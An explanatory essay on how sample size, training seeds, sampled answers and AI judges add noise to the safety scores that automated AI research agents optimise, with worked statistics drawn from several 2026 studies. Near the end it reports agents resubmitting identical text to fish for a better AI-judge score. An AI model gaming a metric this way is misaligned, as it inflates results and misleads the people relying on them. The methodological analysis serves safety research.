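# Noise, cost and changing definitions in metrics that AI agents optimise for safety research

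## What is a safety research metric, and how do AI agents optimise one?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. One branch, alignment, studies whether a system pursues the aims that its developers and users intend. Much of this work is argument or open-ended experiment, but some of it relies on a measurement. Suppose a researcher wants a language model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. She can write a few hundred test questions, count how often the model agrees with a user's mistake, change how she trains it, and count again. This count is a safety research metric, a number that represents how well a model behaves in some respect or how much a training method improves that behaviour.

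A metric also makes it possible to automate the work. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and in its fellowship programme published two studies in which copies of Claude repeatedly invented training methods and tried to raise a safety score, with little human direction. They call such a system an automated alignment researcher (AAR). An AAR is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments. An AI agent is a language model that can run code and use other software over many steps.

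### The search loop

An AAR works in a search loop. It proposes a method, trains a model with it, scores the result, and keeps the method if it beats the best score so far. The method with the best score is called the incumbent. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a minimal example of this loop. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text set aside for testing. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old code. It runs about twelve experiments an hour.

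In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small open models with known faults, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Four other agents first read the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods. Each repair agent then reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate ideas, and writes up its first choice as a short paper without results. The method itself is a complete program that trains the faulty model. A monitor, also a Claude model, reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or text from a stronger model.

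An approved program gets roughly 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then loads the trained model, runs the tests, and returns an overall score, a score for each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and a pass or fail on general abilities such as arithmetic and following instructions. A fail disqualifies the method whatever its safety score. The result goes on the leaderboard, where the other agents can read it and extend the code. The AAR begins its next attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has already tried. The ranking influences what the agents try next, although they don't have to build on the leading method and can still see the losing ones. The method that the researchers finally report comes from the top of the leaderboard.

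*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the earlier of the two studies, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, imposed no fixed sequence of steps. Its agents could train, analyse and submit in any order, and could send predictions to a remote server for scoring any number of times. A prescribed workflow had done worse in development runs because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had run a small test of the premise.

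### What goes into a score

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A seed is the number that fixes those choices. The same program with a different seed produces a slightly different model, and so a slightly different score.

The role of the test items in the search also matters. Items whose scores determine which methods survive form the selection set. A held-out set consists of items that played no part in choosing the method, so it becomes a selection set as soon as someone uses its scores to choose one. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers for their test items from the agents but let them request scores without limit. They therefore concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set", the machine-learning term for data that guide choices.

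Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks per fault as the selection set and kept a further benchmark in files that the agents' user account could not open. They first checked the leaderboard's top method on this hidden benchmark. For their last round of tests, they then used it to choose the best of several leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. Only Petri had played no part in selection. Petri is an open-source auditing tool in which one language model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

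Some tests need only a scoring rule, such as whether the model's answer matches the correct one. Free-form text usually needs an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is the first version of the August study. Its jailbreak audits score a clear refusal as 1 and concrete help with the harmful request as 8 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded those audits.

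### Performance gap recovered

The first study took up weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a stand-in for that situation in which a small, weak model teaches a larger one. The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to work by Burns and colleagues in 2023. It takes three models. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it as the weak teacher. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. And they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Then

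PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of test items right, the student 75%, and the student trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the student trained on true labels. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

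PGR is a ratio, so one more correct answer raises it more when the gap is smaller. In the example, with 500 test items, one more correct answer adds 0.01. The maths models in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) scored 11.4% and 19.6% at the two ends of the gap, also on 500 items, so one more correct answer adds about 0.024.

### Headroom closed

The second study needed a measure for faults that have no weak teacher. For each benchmark, on a scale where 1 is perfect, Chen and colleagues compute

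headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before any repair. They combine the benchmarks for one fault by a geometric mean: with three benchmarks, the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together.

Suppose a model starts at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 on three benchmarks and reaches 0.70, 0.80 and 0.55 after training. It has closed 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 of the headroom on the first, 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 on the second, and 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 on the third. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.29, and their ordinary average is 0.37. If the model had stayed at 0.50 on the third benchmark, the geometric mean would be zero.

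The score is deliberately this severe, so that a method earns no reward for fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. As a result, the worst benchmark also has the most influence on the combined score. Five more points on the third benchmark would raise the combined score from 0.29 to 0.37, while five more on the first would raise it only to 0.31. Similarly, the best method for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its combined score was 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

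Closing half of the PGR gap is a different achievement from closing half of the headroom. The PGR gap ends at the measured performance of a real model, whereas the headroom extends to a perfect score, which perhaps no training method could reach.

### The two Anthropic studies

For the weak-to-strong study, published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues chose two Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The gap between them was wide, and a training run took less than two hours. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

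Each agent had started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97. All these figures come from test items that the agents could query throughout, so they are selection-set scores.

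The study of August 2026 covered ten faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault until the score stopped rising or 48 hours had passed. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. Model use cost roughly $4 per agent-hour, so the maximum for one fault was a little under $1,000, excluding graphics processors.

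Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the fault. For deception, they closed 82% in one run and 85% on average over several runs. Six experienced researchers who proposed methods for deception closed 20% on average.

The human researchers belonged to a group of 28 who had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten faults. The best AAR method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to call this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts per fault. Taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result.

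Two side experiments went beyond small models. In the first, twelve agents at a time worked for a week on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, addressing ten safety dimensions at once. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

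### Which safety questions suit a number

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly ask whether a clear quantitative metric improved. His alignment examples include lowering a model's rate of sycophancy or reward hacking and getting more out of weak-to-strong training. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. An experiment showing that a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned much more broadly belongs here, because its value doesn't depend on raising a score. Conceptual research, such as working out how an AI system might come to deceive its makers, offers no decisive experiment or proof when someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it.

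The same topic can fall under more than one of these headings. Carlsmith counts the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues as normal science, because it asked whether weak supervision could bring out a strong model's abilities at all. But raising the PGR on a fixed pair of models is number-go-up work. Anthropic says it picked the problem because it is "unusually well-suited to automation".

Researchers can sometimes build a metric for a safety question that lacks one, so that AI agents can optimise it. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes this for auditing, the search for hidden faults in a model. Researchers would build tools and judge them by how much they help an auditing agent on standard test cases. The paper also accepts a critic's point that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics". Other questions are hard to measure this way. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*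 (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, and leaves human researchers to decide which numbers are worth raising.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a more basic objection. It points out that nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so every alignment metric is a proxy. People must then judge, without clear criteria, whether a better result on the proxy means a safer system, and they may be systematically bad at this. Chen and colleagues respond by restricting themselves to faults that public benchmarks already cover. The first version of their paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks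 or evaluations", which is more accurate because AI judges grade some of them. The restriction makes the search for fixes safer to automate, but it does not establish that a better benchmark score means a safer system. It also does not help with faults too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

Even a metric that suits the question has four problems. Test sets are small. The August benchmarks average about 200 items each, and a different 200 would give a somewhat different score. Results also vary between runs, because a new seed or a second reading by an AI judge can change a method's score even when the method stays the same. Measurements can be expensive, especially for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. When they are, few methods get even one careful test. Finally, the definition of the score may change during the research. For the week-long runs on ten dimensions,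 Chen and colleagues replaced the plain geometric mean with a version that also counts how many dimensions improved, because under the old formula a single dimension stuck at its baseline would have set the score to zero.

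## How much error comes from a small set of test items?

Researchers want to know how often a model flatters its users in general, but they can test it on only a sample of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool of possible questions. The true score is then the pass rate on the whole pool, and the measured score estimates it.

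Rerunning a test does not measure the error that comes from having few items, because the items stay the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, an AI agent test with fewer than 100 tasks, because they are based only on repeated runs.

### The error in one pass rate

Suppose a model passes a randomly drawn item with probability p. Its score on that item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average is p, and the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When items are independent their variances add, so the average over n items has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error:

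standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a pass rate of 70% on 200 items, the standard error is 3.2 points and the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

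Chen and colleagues included a safety benchmark only if it had at least 25 scorable samples (the average was about 200), so that a score could "separate a real gain from noise". With 25 samples and a pass rate of 70%, though, the 95% confidence interval extends 18 points either way, so only a very large gain could be distinguished from noise.

### Comparing two models on the same items

A search loop tests whether a new method beats an old one. Much of the error in that comparison cancels if both models answer the same items, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If they answer separate sets of items, the variances of their scores add.

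Let g be the share of items that only the new model passes, and h the share that only the old model passes. On each item the difference between the models is +1, −1 or 0. Its average is g − h, and its average square is g + h. Therefore

standard error of the paired difference = √((g + h − (g − h)²)/n).

Suppose an old model scores 60% and a new one 70% on the same 200 items, with the new model passing 30 items that the old one failed and failing 10 that the old one passed. The standard error of the 10-point gain is then 3.1 points, so the gain is 3.2 standard errors. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 200 items, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the same gain only 2.1 standard errors. The 160 items on which the models agree give no evidence about which is better, so a sign test uses only the other 40. If neither model were better, a split at least as uneven as 30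 to 10 would occur about once in 450 trials.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the models agree. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p). The standard error of a comparison is therefore roughly that of a single score, which is about 30% lower than the error with separate item sets. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance on separate items, but by 8 points on the same items.

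Wang also re-analysed results on 500 programming tasks from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the runs. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the rule is only a reasonable guess for safety benchmarks graded by an AI judge. For searches with many candidates, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired formula to any number of models tested on the same items.

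### Related items count as fewer

The formulas above assume that items are independent. Benchmark items often aren't, because several questions are about the same passage or many variants are generated from one template. A model that passes one variant will probably pass the others, so the extra variants add little information.

Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure how much precision is lost when items share a source. Here m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items, which equals the full number of items when ρ is 0 and the number of sources when ρ is 1.

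Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school maths problems that come in many variants of each template. The correlation between results on problems from the same template (ρ) was about 0.74. At that correlation, a hundred problems from ten templates have a design effect of 7.7, so they give about as much information as 13 independent problems. Across repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 points with a hundred. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score in only 51% of the draws from ten templates.

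However, how closely test items are related varies widely. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ was below 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another.

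The usual remedy is to treat the source as the unit of analysis. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, estimates error by resampling whole groups of related items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. Chen and colleagues similarly applied their minimum of 25 to the underlying scenarios of a template-generated set, not to its expanded rows. Their average of 200 refers to test examples, so related examples in a benchmark may be equivalent to fewer independent ones.

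Item sampling also accounts for only part of the error. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those corrected to include variation between AI judges and prompts.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" rule for 95% intervals relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked these intervals on simulated tests with 3 to 100 items. At 100 items, the intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often.

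The method fails near pass rates of 0% and 100%. If a model passes all 25 items of a small benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, runs from 87% to 100% for the same result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for single pass rates. For paired comparisons, related items and scores that are not simple averages, they recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad prior over possible pass rates and update it on the results.

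When test items come from very few sources, such as templates or repositories, confidence intervals can be unreliable even if researchers account for the grouping. Qiu resampled whole templates or repositories and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. A set with one source contains no information about how sources differ. Qiu addressed this by estimating that variation beforehand, from other questions or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark.

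For a benchmark with 200 independent items and a middling pass rate, I would expect none of this to matter much.

It matters for the smallest benchmarks and for methods that come close to a perfect score, such as the one that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking.

### Ratio scores magnify the error

Both PGR and headroom closed divide a gain by a gap. When the gap is smaller than 1, dividing by it enlarges the error along with the gain.

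In a hypothetical weak-to-strong test with 1,000 items, the teacher scores 70%, the student trained on the teacher's labels 75%, and the student trained on true labels 80%, so the PGR is 0.5. The 75% score has a standard error of 1.4 points. Dividing that by the 10-point gap between 70% and 80% gives a standard error of 0.14 in PGR, and a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.77. The other two scores also have sampling error. If the three errors were independent, the total standard error would be about 0.17, though testing all three models on the same items should reduce it.

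Headroom closed similarly magnifies the error in a score. On 200 items, a method that raises the score from a baseline of 0.60 to 0.70 closes 25% of the headroom. The score's standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and dividing it by the headroom of 0.40 gives a standard error of 8 percentage points for headroom closed. The multiplier grows with the baseline, from 2.5 at 0.60 to 10 at 0.90. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks with baselines of 0.90 or more because these benchmarks left little room to improve, and the rule also limits this magnification.

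In a geometric mean, the weakest benchmark contributes most of the error. The model in the earlier example closed 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10 of the headroom on three benchmarks, for a combined score of 0.29. With 200 items per benchmark, the third fraction has a standard error of 0.07. A change of one standard error in that fraction alone would raise the combined score to 0.35 or lower it to 0.20. About one time in 13, a new set of items would put the third benchmark at or below its baseline, which would make the combined score zero.

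A ratio is meaningless when its denominator might be zero. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, describes Fieller's method, which gives unbounded limits when the denominator does not differ significantly from zero. The safety paper *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) turns this into a rule that a ratio should be reported only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero.

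A ratio can pass that check and still be imprecise. The maths models in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* had a gap of 8.2 points on 500 items. If the errors at its two ends are independent, the gap's 95% interval runs from about 4 to 13 points. A student's gain of 4 points could then be anywhere from a third of the gap to all of it.

### Every candidate shares the baseline's error

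Researchers usually measure the baseline once and compare every method with it. Suppose the measured baseline is 0.60 but the true one is 0.63. A method with a true score of 0.70 appears to have closed 25% of the headroom when it has closed 19%. A method with a true score of 0.80 appears to have closed 50% when it has closed 46%. Testing more methods does not average this error away, because the error shifts every method's result in the same direction.

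An error in a baseline shared by all methods doesn't change their ranking on a single benchmark, but it can change which method wins when gains on several benchmarks are combined with a geometric mean. For example, if method A gains 10 points on each of two benchmarks and method B gains 20 on the first and 5 on the second, they tie, because 10 × 10 equals 20 × 5. If the second baseline was measured 2 points too high, the true gains on that benchmark are 12 for A and 7 for B, so B is ahead (140 against 120). If it was measured 2 points too low, the true gains are 8 and 3, so A is ahead (80 against 60).

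### The August study's capability check

Chen and colleagues wanted to rule out methods that made a model safer by making it less able. They tested every method on 300 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 prompts from IFEval (following explicit instructions). They drew these items once and reused them for every model and method. A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

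This rule is lenient. With 200 items and pass rates around 60–70%, each interval extends 6 or 7 points either way, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. With 300 items, the required drop is about 11 points. Chen and colleagues give the same range of roughly 11 to 13 points and conclude that the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that capability is unchanged.

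All ten reported methods passed, even though IFEval scores fell in every one. The IFEval drops were 9.5 to 12.0 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. GSM8K fell by 10.0 points for reward hacking and 5.0 for social bias. MMLU stayed level or rose in eight of the ten.

Part of the problem is that two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. Checking for overlap adds the two standard errors, whereas the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. On the same 200 items, an ordinary unpaired test would flag drops above 9 or 10 points, and a paired test would flag drops above about 7 by Wang's rule.

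A drop of 9.5 points is a net loss of 19 prompts out of 200. A sign test would find it significant if fewer than about 94 prompts had switched between pass and fail. Two unrelated models with pass rates of 65% and 55.5% would disagree on about 97, so the trained model and its starting point need to agree only slightly more often than chance for the drop to count as significant. A stricter check would disqualify more harmless methods by bad luck, and Chen and colleagues had to run the check on every submission.

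Pooling the ten results gives further evidence. If training had no effect on instruction following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. This sign test can detect a consistent decline even when no single result is significant.

The ten results are not independent, however, because the runs used only five base models. Qwen3.5-2B was the base for three faults, three other models for two each, and Gemma-2-2B for one. If Qwen3.5-2B did unusually well by chance on these 200 prompts before training, all three models trained from it would appear to get worse. Counting each base model once, the probability is 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32. Even that may be too low, because all five models answered the same prompts.

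Still, chance is a poor explanation for drops this large. The five largest come from four different base models, so a single unusually high baseline score cannot explain them. Instruction following almost certainly got worse. In the web version of the paper, Chen and colleagues describe the methods as "largely preserving general capability", which fits these results better than "preserving" in the PDF.

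### How many items does a given gain require?

Researchers can work out the necessary number of items before they run a test. They choose how often they will accept a false alarm, usually 5% of the time, and how often they want to detect a real gain, usually 80%. For a gain of size δ, Miller's formula then reduces to

n = 7.85 × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models on one item. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the thresholds for the two error rates.

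The table applies the formula to models with pass rates near 50%, with results rounded to two figures. For separate item sets, n is the number of items in each set and V is 0.5. For the same items, V is 0.25 by Wang's rule. The last column is for cases where researchers average many answers to each item, which removes most of the randomness. It uses V = 1/12, which holds if item difficulty is spread evenly and the two models' average scores per item have a correlation of 0.5.

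| Gain to detect | Separate item sets | Same items, one answer each | Same items, many answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 780 | 260 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 | 65 |

Miller's example uses the same assumptions as the last column but sets V = 1/9, which gives 969 questions to detect a gain of 3 points. Those assumptions should give V = 1/12, and so about 730 questions. His advice that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions still seems sensible, because many evaluations collect only one answer per question. If the questions are related, the number needed rises further, in proportion to the design effect.

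An average benchmark in the August study can therefore detect a difference of about 10 points between two methods. At a baseline of 0.60, that is a difference of 25 percentage points in headroom closed. Using three to five benchmarks per fault adds test items, but combining the scores with a geometric mean loses some of the benefit.

Small differences in PGR are even harder to establish. The best method in the weak-to-strong study scored 0.97, and another that Wen and colleagues describe scored 0.93. On the hypothetical test with a 10-point gap, this difference is 0.4 points of accuracy, or four items in 1,000. Confirming it would take roughly 100,000 items. The increase from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 would be 7.4 points, which a test of 1,000 items could easily detect.

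Wen and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score on a held-out evaluation rose by 0.5 points, which they judged to be within the noise floor, the amount a score typically moves when the method is unchanged. If the score was a pass rate near 50%, reliably detecting a gain of this size would take nearly 80,000 items.

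## How much do training seeds, AI judges and repeated runs change a score?

Even with 80,000 test items, Wen and colleagues could not have learned how much the score would change with a new training seed, because they would still have tested only the models they had trained. A search by AI agents has the same problem on a larger scale, since a second search from the same starting point would probably produce a different method with a different score.

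Adding more items does reduce some kinds of random error. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. An AI judge may also grade the same answer differently the second time. Each extra item adds a new answer and a new grade, so these errors average out along with item-sampling error. But they still change the score when the same set of items is tested again.

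### One term for each source

Suppose researchers want to know how well a search procedure works. They run the search r times, and each run reports one method. They train each method with s seeds, give every trained model the same n items, collect k answers per item, and have the judge read each answer q times. If the sources of error are independent, the average score has

variance = I/n + R/r + S/(rs) + O/(rsnk) + J/(rsnkq).

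Here I is the variance between items, R between search runs, S between training seeds, O between answers to the same item, and J between readings of the same answer. Each denominator is the number of independent draws from that source. For a single fixed method, the R/r term is omitted and r is 1.

Take a method with a pass rate of 70%. One pass-or-fail result then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose that 0.12 of this comes from items, 0.07 from answers and 0.02 from readings, and that the seed shifts the true pass rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, so S is 0.04², or 0.0016. With one answer per item and one reading per answer, the formula gives these standard errors:

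| Seeds | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 800 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | unlimited | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 200 | 3.3 points |

Testing four training seeds on 200 items each requires as many answers as testing one seed on 800 items, plus three more training runs. It gives a smaller error than testing one seed on any number of items could.

Multiplying the number of seeds reduces the error more than multiplying the number of items by the same factor whenever S is larger than I/n. In this example, that happens when the seed standard deviation is above 2.4 points. If it were only 1 point, using 800 items would reduce the error to 1.9 points, while using four seeds would reduce it only to 2.7.

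Seeds matter more when researchers compare two methods on the same items. Much of the item error cancels, but each method has its own seed error, and the two variances add. With one seed per method and a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, the difference between the methods has a seed error of 5.7 points. At a baseline of 0.60, that is an error of 14 percentage points in headroom closed.

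### Training seeds

A seed standard deviation of 4 points is high but realistic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one seed gave 73% and another gave 82%. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Randomness in the answers could account for at most 2 points of that. The estimate probably overstates the typical standard deviation, because it comes from the widest spread among many combinations.

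Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful whatever the seed, which supports the main finding. Sampling answers with more randomness had a smaller effect on the Llama models. It made them more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that Fraser and colleagues warn that a single seed could have led to a different conclusion.

Seeds can also reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods meant to stop people from retraining an open model for harmful purposes. The main results used one seed. RepNoise did better in two of the simulated attacks, one with 20 passes through the attacker's data and one with a particular learning rate (the size of each training step). The paper repeated those two attacks with three seeds. Lower harmful scores are better:

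| Attack | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| Learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

RepNoise won only with the first seed. Three seeds don't establish which method is better on average. In the attack with 20 passes, BECON leads by 6.8 points, with a standard error of 8.6. But they do show that RepNoise is far less predictable, which matters to a developer who will release one model. They also show that the noise floor can differ greatly between methods, so the noise floor of an existing method may be a poor guide to that of a new one. The paper repeated only the attacks in which RepNoise had initially done better, so BECON's results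 against the other attacks come from one seed.

The seed used to pretrain the starting model can also affect a score. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per set and two separate safety training runs from each pretrained model. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, and the pretraining run for 32%. The safety training seed, which changed only the order of the training examples, accounted for 19% (95% interval 11% to 37%).

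Among models that share their pretraining data, the safety-training seed accounts for a little over a third of the variance (19 of 51 points). An AAR usually starts every attempt from the same pretrained model, so repeating its best method with new safety-training seeds would miss the rest of the variance. Measuring that would require pretraining the model again.

Readers often cannot check how much these factors change a score. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) ran most of its fine-tuning experiments with three seeds but reports the mean, so readers cannot tell whether the runs agreed. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

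Training seeds also affect interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine of them on the same data with different seeds. Two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features, and about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with different seeds shared 30%.

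Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did, with a feature reappearing on average in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The two papers' percentages are not directly comparable, because these autoencoders had half as many features as the nine that Paulo and Belrose compared, and the test for a match was looser. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The unstable features contributed little to reconstructing the model's activity, and as a group they covered much the same region of it with every seed. A safety metric that relies on one particular feature could therefore disappear with a new seed, while a metric based on the whole set should be steadier.

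### Sampled outputs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), decisions to refuse or comply flipped 19.4% of the time at temperature 1 and still flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) shows the effect of sampling alone, because its method edits a model's weights directly, without a training run. When the answers were sampled again with two further seeds, a model's rate of honest answers changed by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The method's lead over its comparison method changed more, because both methods had new answers. On three of the models, the lead in a single sample ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points, and three of the six new confidence intervals included zero.

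Pooling the three samples gave significant leads of 5.5, 3.7 and 7.8 points on three models. On a fourth, the pooled results were 7 points worse than those from a simple instruction to be honest, a gap the first sample was too noisy to detect.

On benchmarks with correct answers, Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in models' answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. Averaging many answers per question on HumanEval would reduce the gap needed for significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4. This is often the improvement that takes the least compute, since it needs no extra training. It does not reduce S, because all the answers come from the same trained model.

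### The judge

Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team logs automated research runs, has groups of Claude agents compete to raise a score. In one run, the agents wrote a blog post for AI judges to grade, partly through a debate about it. An agent noted that the same text had scored 5.75 and 3.0 in the debate. Scores across all drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33, so the two gradings differed by nearly two thirds of the range. The agents soon began resubmitting identical text in the hope of a better score.

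Other judges are much steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models repeat their verdicts ten times at temperature 0. On a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdicts ever differed. Ayyagari suspects that the servers cause these changes, because their rounding can depend on which requests they process together, but did not test this.

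Much of this noise averages out across hundreds of items. Gemini picked the same top models in all ten repeats, but the two Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between repeats. One of them, Sonnet 4.6, also graded the August study's Petri audits, though there it rated whole conversations instead of choosing between two answers.

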